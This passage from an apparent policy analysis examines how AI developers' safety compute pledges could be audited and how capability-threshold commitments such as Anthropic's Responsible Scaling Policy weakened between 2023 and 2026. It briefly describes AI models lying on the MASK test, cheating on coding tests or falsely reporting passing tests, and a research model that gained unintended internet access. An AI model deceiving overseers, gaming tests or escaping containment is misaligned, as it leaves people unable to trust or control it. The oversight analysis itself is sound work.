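The argument for counting them is that monitoring reduces risk today, which many research projects never will. OpenAI's 2023 wording allows for this. The company expected teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment by "developing new methods" and by "scaling them up to deployment", and one of the methods it had in mind was using AI to help people supervise other AI. Leike described something similar when he imagined another team spending much of the compute to run his team's methods at scale.

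The argument against counting monitoring as safety spending is that it is a cost of running a dangerous model. A firm whose model can hack into other companies has to monitor it closely, and pay for more monitoring the more it uses the model. If that counts as safety spending, the firm's safety share can rise because its models have become more dangerous. Research can also produce knowledge that makes the next model safer, whereas monitoring mostly protects against harm while it is running. Routine monitoring is neither research nor testing, so it would not count as safety compute in the usual sense.

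The choice could determine whether OpenAI has met its pledge. A fifth of the company's capacity at the end of 2023 was 0.04 gigawatts. At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring would use that much power once it covered 0.2 gigawatts of inference, about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI expected to have at the end of 2025. On the narrowest reading, the pledge requires a fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years. A single year of such monitoring would then be enough to fulfil it, leaving aside the chips that OpenAI had on order in July 2023. OpenAI does not claim this in its August statement, which does not mention the 2023 pledge.

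A developer could avoid the problem by promising separate amounts for research and for safeguards, though only the research needs a guaranteed share. For monitoring, it is more useful to promise coverage, such as monitoring every model above a certain capability. The developer would then have to pay whatever that cost.

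## Auditing how compute is used

If OpenAI published how much compute it had given to safety research, outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. Lifland's verified compute allocation disclosures would let a company prove such a figure, because an outside auditor would check its reports. A week after Lifland's article, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how a company could produce the figure. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research, so they most want to measure capabilities work, but the same records would show whether a company had kept a promise about safety compute. The proposal is a quick draft, and Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, that they were not very confident in any given detail.

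Lifland says the auditor has to establish both that the company uses the compute the auditor can see in the way it claims, and that it uses no other compute. Financial auditors face similar problems with misclassified expenses and undisclosed bank accounts. Good internal records help a lot in catching misclassified expenses, but much less in finding undisclosed accounts.

### From a log of jobs to a published split

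Dean and Larsen start with a log of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the company also records who owns it, which code and datasets it uses, and which AI agent, if any, started it. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange is later used for training. The log also links each job to any others it launches, because one instruction to an AI agent can start many experiments and an auditor needs to trace them all to a purpose.

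The company also keeps transcripts, except for customers whose agreements forbid it. For those customers, an auditor could see how much compute an account used, but not what the customer used it for.

Next, the company converts its different chips to a single unit. Suppose it has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are four times as fast, and its safety researchers use 200 of the old ones. They have 10 percent of the chips but only 4 percent of the computing power. The company could also compare chips by memory or by the connections between devices, which the United Nations brief lists alongside operations per second as things inspectors could measure. If the new chips were two and a half times as good for work limited by memory, the safety share would be 5.7 percent by that measure. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish its conversion ratios, which would let readers redo the calculation.

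The company then sorts its jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using a mixture of AI and human judgment. Anthropic has already used AI to sort its research tasks, though to measure how far AI had automated them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and other internal documents. Its model Claude analyzed how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. This method makes it practical to sort thousands of jobs, but a company would be relying on its own model to judge its work. An auditor could reduce that problem by repeating the exercise with another developer's model.

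Some of a company's chips are idle at any given time, perhaps because they are spares, under repair or waiting to enter service. Dean and Larsen would have the company estimate this idle compute separately. An auditor would want some evidence for the estimate, because the company could hide work by reporting busy chips as idle. Electricity records could help, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

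Finally, the company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies it. Dean and Larsen propose that the report explain the methods, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen at random but with a higher chance of selection for projects that used more compute.

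A sample of 30 is more powerful than it may sound. If a fraction $f$ of the compute in that category really belongs under capabilities, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in the sample is roughly

$$1-(1-f)^{30}$$

If a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If a twentieth is mislabelled, the chance is 79 percent, and drawing a new sample every two weeks would soon make up the difference. But the company writes the descriptions, so a mislabelled project can appear in the sample without anybody recognising it. To catch it, the auditor would have to compare the descriptions with the code and data in the log.

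Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the split where false statements bring penalties, such as in their financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. The public might still see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review by a nonprofit evaluator, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

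### Four percent or six?

Dean and Larsen invented a disclosure to show what the result might look like. The right-hand column below shows the two research shares recalculated as percentages of research and development (R&D) compute alone.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | |
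| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 94% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 6% |
| Idle | 7% | |

The item for customer use that feeds training covers computation that both serves customers and produces training data, as when a company answers a customer's question and later trains a model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen add this 2 percent to capabilities R&D, which brings the total for capabilities to 66 percent.

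Non-capabilities R&D takes 4 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent of R&D compute, which is 68 percent of the total. A company could truthfully advertise either figure. If it also counted the safeguard classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse, it could report that 8 percent of its compute goes to safety. If it then treated the classifiers as part of R&D, the safety share of R&D compute would be 8 out of 72, or 11 percent. The company could therefore claim from 4 to 11 percent using the same log, and an auditor who checked only the entries would find nothing wrong. A pledge has to specify the categories, and the total they are measured against, before the audit starts.

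Anthropic published the first real figure of this kind in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

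Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, like the figures in the right-hand column of the table, whereas OpenAI pledged 20 percent of all the compute it had secured. If R&D also took 68 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have received about 4 percent of the total, and comparing the 6 percent directly with OpenAI's pledge would overstate Anthropic's share by about half.

Measuring a single week can also mislead, because a lab's compute use changes when a large training run starts or ends. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute a week for R&D, 6 of them for safety. When a large training run ends, its R&D compute drops to 60 units, and the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent even though safety work still uses 6 units. An average over several months would be harder to distort, whether by accident or by picking a favorable week.

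The figure was Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic planned to embed independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor measurements like this one, but for now readers have only the company's word. IT之家 reported that Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not show how much effort goes into safety overall. For example, twenty people reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception may use far less compute than a single training experiment.

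### Research that serves both purposes

Anthropic's 6 percent also depends on how the company classified research that advances both safety and capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method to get AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also turned language models into products that people would pay for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

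Other safety work has similar side effects.

| Research | Use for safety | Use for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model not to cheat on coding tests | People can trust its reports of success | It writes code that works |
| Writing hard hacking tasks to test a model | The developer learns how dangerous the model is | The tasks can serve as training exercises |
| Studying how a model computes its answers | Researchers may find hidden aims | They may find ways to train models more efficiently |
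| Building an AI that runs alignment experiments | Safety research speeds up | The same system can run other experiments |

Some researchers welcome this overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide written partly for people who work on capabilities, disputes that the two kinds of research are unrelated or in conflict, and encourages readers to choose projects that advance both. That may be good career advice, but for an auditor it means that the researchers themselves may sincerely disagree about whether a project counts as capabilities or alignment research.

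Dean and Larsen handle the overlap strictly, counting compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Under this rule, all the work in the table would probably count as capabilities work, except hacking tasks that the developer kept out of training. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use non-capabilities compute to make its models much more capable.

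For Westover and Sheffield, a definition of capabilities work must meet two criteria besides holding up when companies reframe their projects. Limiting the compute that counts as capabilities work should substantially slow AI progress, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, which they can do even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so the auditor doesn't have to argue over hundreds of small projects.

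Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work is a very simple definition that passes all three tests. But Westover and Sheffield think a narrower definition may be worth the trouble. It leaves companies some compute for improving safety and lets them keep serving customers, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both.

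The exemption for product development makes non-capabilities research a broader category than safety research. The 4 percent in the example disclosure could include work on a billing page. It could also leave out most of a safety team's work, if that work makes models more useful. So this 4 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent may not measure the same kind of work, even as shares of the same total.

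A strict rule makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, where the main danger is that forbidden work will slip through, but under a spending pledge it could discourage valuable safety research. Suppose a lab uses 4 units of compute on pure safety research and 8 on research that serves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen's rule would count only 4 units toward the pledge, while a rule based on the researchers' intentions would count all 12. To reach 12 under the strict rule, the lab might replace the mixed projects with others chosen because they had no commercial use. Some of the mixed projects, such as better ways to supervise a model's work, may be among the most valuable safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns about a similar effect, and its seven principles aim partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risk responsibly.

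The lenient rule has a worse problem, because almost any project can have a safety rationale. More reliable models are safer in some respects, and most capabilities research makes models more reliable at something. A company could report mixed work separately, so that readers could apply whichever rule they preferred. This would be better than a single disputed number, but companies would have a strong incentive to classify ordinary capabilities research as mixed.

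### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that a company required to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety either publish what it produces with that compute or donate the compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published, so they wouldn't need to decide whether each project was really about safety.

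The rule relies on competition between companies. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the research and then share the results with every rival. It would do better to use that compute for safety and keep its capabilities research private. Egregious violations would also be easy to notice, since anyone could read the work.

The incentive is strong but incomplete. A published training method may still be worth more to the company that found it, because its systems already suit the method and its staff already understand it. The rule would also need a deadline for publishing, because a company that released its results a year late would already have had most of the benefit.

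Requiring a company to publish all its code may make safety research less relevant. The company might keep its newest models and algorithms out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them, so safety researchers would be studying something other than the systems it was about to release. Leaks would also help foreign competitors, which is why the AI Futures Project is less keen on making all AI research public when only one country does so. Some safety results would be risky to release as well. A paper on how to get past a misuse filter helps both the people who maintain the filter and those who want to defeat it.

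The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish their results by default, along with all code except types cleared in advance for withholding, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and be instructed to make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public.

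That last instruction brings back part of the classification problem, because auditors can't ensure that capabilities progress is public unless they can recognise it. But they would only have to recognise it when a company asked for an exception, and a company that asked for many would attract attention.

The AI Futures Project is unsure of the details and recommends starting with about 5 percent of compute, little enough that companies could spend all of it on capabilities without great harm. If the publication rule produced useful safety research and not too much capabilities progress, the share could rise to perhaps 25 percent. The project considers a second option competitive with this one, in which companies would keep their safety research private and auditors would verify its purpose and estimate how much any capabilities findings would be worth to the company's best models. This would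 protect secrets and keep the research close to the real systems, but it would require auditors to make judgments that the publication rule mostly avoids.

### Compute outside the firm

Even a perfect log of a company's own data centres would miss anything the company ran elsewhere. Dean and Larsen say they worry most about two loopholes, external compute and capabilities research misclassified as safety research, partly because neither requires anyone to lie. Staff under pressure to meet a target may find that a contractor can do the work, or that a project sounds like safety research. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in their reports that they are doing neither of these things, so that nobody can later claim to have misunderstood.

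Several kinds of external compute could matter. A company can rent chips from a cloud provider without the auditor knowing. It can also use another developer's models for its own research, as Lifland notes, or pay another company to generate training data. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy data generated by outside AI or train on their customers' data. It thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify these promises if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer to have auditors with extensive access too.

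An auditor needs an independent figure for total compute use to check whether the log is complete. Purchase orders, leases and electricity bills could provide one. Epoch AI also estimates, from outside the companies, how much compute each of the largest developers uses, including rented compute, which is most of the total for some of them. A large gap between such an estimate and the company's log would be worth investigating, but the estimate is too rough to reveal a small one.

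The contracts themselves would be better evidence, but they are often private. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing did not include its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The paper argues that securities rules require the company to disclose them.

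Cloud providers could help auditors find hidden work. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist developed a method for detecting when developers split up or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation. They based it on what cloud providers can realistically do and judged that it would probably work. Frontier developers also need so many chips that only a few companies can supply them, so an auditor would have few providers to ask.

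More automatic methods are further off. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that the technical tools for verifying what AI data centres are doing aren't ready to deploy. David is writing about treaties, where each country might expect the other to use state resources to cheat. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors working inside the companies, backed by a government, should be enough for rules within one country.

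Hiding compute is a much less effective way to cheat on a safety pledge than mislabelling research. Suppose a company has promised 10 percent of its compute to safety but uses only 8 units out of 100. It can report 10 percent by relabelling 2 units of other research as safety. It would have to hide 20 units to get the same result, because 8 is 10 percent of the remaining 80. The two methods are nearly equal for evading a limit on capabilities research. If the limit is 20 percent and the company uses 22 units out of 100 for capabilities, it could relabel 2 of those units or hide 2.5 of them. An auditor with limited time should therefore concentrate on the labels when the pledge sets a minimum share for safety, but look just as hard for hidden chips when it limits capabilities research.

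### An error of six percent

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies would have a lot to gain from cheating, and executives, or staff acting without their knowledge, could submit false reports. Dean and Larsen believe that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even where there is significant pressure to cheat.

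They state this figure in summary without saying what it is a percentage of. Since the disclosure divides up all of a company's compute, the figure most naturally means 6 percent of all compute, or 6 percentage points. It could also mean that auditors might miss 6 percent of a company's capabilities research, which in the example disclosure would be 6 percent of 66, or about 4 points.

On either reading, the margin of error is at least as large as all non-capabilities R&D in the example. A company that did no safety research could report 4 percent and stay within that margin. Anthropic's 6 percent of R&D compute would be just as hard to confirm, since it is about 4 percent of total compute if the company's overall split resembles the example.

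The choice of reading matters more once a company has moved compute out of capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's second example, capabilities work takes 20 percent of compute and non-capabilities R&D takes 11 percent. An error of 6 percentage points could account for more than half of that 11 percent, whereas an error of 6 percent of the capabilities compute is only 1.2 points.

More frequent reports would not necessarily reduce the error in the reported share of safety research. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a year, but a company that wants to look safer will mislabel its research in the same direction every time. Trends could still be informative, because exaggerating by the same amount each time can't make the share rise.

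If the error is 6 points, small pledges are hardly worth auditing by classification. A 5 percent pledge would fall within the margin of error, which is another reason for the AI Futures Project to have companies publish their research when pledges start at that level. A company that reported 20 percent would have used at least 14 percent of its compute for safety, and one that reported a third, at least 27 percent. The audit could also distinguish 20 percent from the 1 or 2 percent that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received, provided the pledge had specified which teams and which compute to count.

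## Promises to pause or add safeguards at a capability threshold

A spending pledge costs a developer money from the day it takes effect, whereas a promise to pause at a capability threshold requires little beyond testing until a model comes near the threshold. A developer whose models never become that dangerous gives up nothing by making the promise.

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a promise that applies only once a model reaches a capability threshold, as AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' commitments, points out. Suppose one executive thinks there is a 5 percent chance that next year's model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and another thinks the chance is 60 percent. They will struggle to agree on how much to spend today, but both could accept a rule that the company won't release such a model without filters and better security. If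 complying would cost $1 billion, the sceptic expects the rule to cost $50 million, while the worried executive expects it to cost $600 million and thinks the protection is well worth that.

The same arithmetic makes the promise fragile. If the model turns out to be dangerous, keeping the promise will cost $1 billion, and a sceptic who agreed to an expected cost of $50 million may want to renegotiate. Years of keeping such a promise while it costs nothing are weak evidence that a developer will keep it when it becomes expensive.

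### The parts of the promise

A complete promise of this kind has six parts. The examples below come from various versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which ability triggers the duty | The model could significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make and use a biological weapon |
| Test | How and when the developer checks | A full assessment after six months of improvements, or sooner if training grows enough |
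| Safeguard | What the developer must have in place | Filters that are hard to evade, and security for the weights |
| Consequence | What happens without the safeguard | The developer does not train or release the model |
| Decision-maker | Who judges whether the developer has met the conditions | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| Exceptions and amendments | When the duty lapses, and how the developer can change it | The board approves a new version |

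One vague part can make a promise ineffective even when the other parts are strict. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability "High" under its safety framework. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. On that reading, the duty depends on an ability that OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate.

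Google faced a dispute over whether an update required new testing. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". That same month, an updated "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode was already running on this new model.

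In both cases the company interpreted its own rule, and nobody outside could overrule it. Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment.

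The chief executive and the same officer, who judge models against the policy, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so no advance notice is required.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI, an AI governance research group, describes it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep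 similar ones.

| Version | Effective | On pausing | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Defines levels 2 and 3 in detail, and leaves later levels largely undefined |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; replaces fixed tests with a written case that the model is far from a threshold |
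| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No change | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No change | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the general promise; keeps a duty to delay in two competitive situations | Adds published safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
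| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change | The trust can request outside reviews of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change | Revises the AI research threshold again |

Anthropic was already loosening some requirements before it dropped the pause. In October 2024, it admitted on its policy updates page that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the safety margin the policy required. It promised to track compliance better, but it also doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and removed the fixed margin. It had a sensible reason for the longer interval, since the old schedule had pushed staff to test often instead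 of thoroughly.

The May 2025 change is more awkward because Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its level 3 security had to stop in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards to a model. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees stealing the weights would hardly affect that danger. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the argument long before the standard was about to apply.

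Level 3 is also the best evidence that the promise worked. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that having to comply had pushed it to build increasingly accurate filters against biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and governments later drew on the idea in their laws.

The thresholds proved much less useful. Anthropic had expected that crossing one would give it clear evidence to show governments and other companies. Instead its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. On 10 February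 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI research threshold, but noted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It gave three reasons: the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company might be unable to build the higher-level safeguards alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that the strictest of RAND's own security standards was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

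Version 3.0 introduced a distinction between what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### What the policy still requires

An appendix to version 3.4 describes two situations in which Anthropic must delay development and deployment. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

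In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

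These clauses do not cover what seems to be the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic left this case out deliberately, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

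AI Lab Watch had recommended commitments that depend on rivals for this kind of problem, where a measure would help if every company took it but would burden a company that acted alone and be ineffective. It also asked developers to explain how they could get assurance about the others. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and will have to use its judgment. Without an agreed way to provide that information, two companies could both carry on even though each was willing to stop. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a pause in AI development if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

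### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers have also made their promises depend on competitors. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with three frameworks from 2025.

| Developer and version | If safeguards are missing | How rivals affect the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delays in the two situations above | It must delay if it is well ahead, or if all its close rivals can show strong safety |
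| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at the "High" level; at "Critical", no further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May put release or development on hold | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
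| Meta, February 2025 | No release at "high" risk; stops development at "critical" risk | It counts only dangers that its model would uniquely make possible |

OpenAI says it will use its exception only if it announces the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition allows a large cut in safeguards if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the rival's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet this condition.

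Meta's commitment also depends on rivals, though less obviously. Its duty applies only if its model would be the only one that makes some dangerous act possible, so a single reckless release by another company can end that duty without Meta invoking an exception. There is a fair argument for this condition, since a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first, but if every developer reasons this way, the most reckless one effectively sets the standard for all of them.

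In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". It adds that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who are seriously worried about advanced AI, so other reviewers might have described the changes less harshly. Anthropic's own documents also show that it dropped its promise.

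### A limit of 50 percent

Elon Musk's company xAI made a promise with a much clearer threshold. In August 2025 it published a framework that, as Gallagher describes it, barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, which tests whether models will say things they do not believe.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do, than when it only answers questions. A coding model could also do harm by falsely reporting that its program passed every test.

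A developer might reasonably set different limits for different uses, but it needs to set them before it has a model that fails. If xAI can exempt a model by describing its purpose, the limit binds only the models that xAI chooses to call general. The limit was also lenient. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, met it with a score of 49 percent, which means it lied about half the time by this measure.

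### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training in August 2026 partly because its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. According to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

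On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would stop any work on Astra that lacked stronger security controls. On 18 August it revealed a wider pause. For two weeks it had suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

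OpenAI's halt to insecure work on Astra came close to what its framework required. Under the 2025 text, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. But OpenAI had said only that Astra might be at that level, so it either acted early as a precaution or used the uncertainty to avoid a formal finding. The framework less clearly required the wider pause, which affected models other than Astra and which OpenAI attributed partly to the Hugging Face break-in and to how fast its internal research was moving.

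Some of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones. According to the article, people online asked how outsiders could check that OpenAI had finished strengthening its security, and some wondered whether other labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. A published promise would help with that suspicion, because outsiders could compare the pause with conditions the company had set before it had anything to explain.

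OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The trigger was a containment failure rather than a capability threshold. Safety frameworks mostly focus on what a model could do, but by the autumn of 2026 the more urgent evidence often came from what models had already done. A promise to stop after certain kinds of incident would have covered both of OpenAI's pauses more directly than one tied to capabilities.

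### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, as measured by the computing power and efficiency that go into them, they would instead improve 81-fold.

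On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a revised prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the changes between drafts. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened in the past. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new finding on the company's news or policy pages.

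It makes sense to let expectations count because the research that improves a model takes place months before its test scores show the improvement, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. Anthropic was also already close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

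But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing the company's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus did not specify the models or the expected amount of acceleration.

The finding committed Anthropic to very little. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, records of all critical development work that AI can search for signs of trouble, more systematic tests of alignment, and risk reports with outside review. None of these plans requires it to stop. Outside review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed it, so on a literal reading the company had met the threshold even though none of its models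 had.

The two clauses about delay probably didn't apply either. For either to apply, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence of a secure lead, or strong evidence that every close competitor was safe. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios).

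According to the essay, published on 30 November, Anthropic had nonetheless postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

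In the same essay, Amodei made a new promise that for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Straits Times pointed out that he had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

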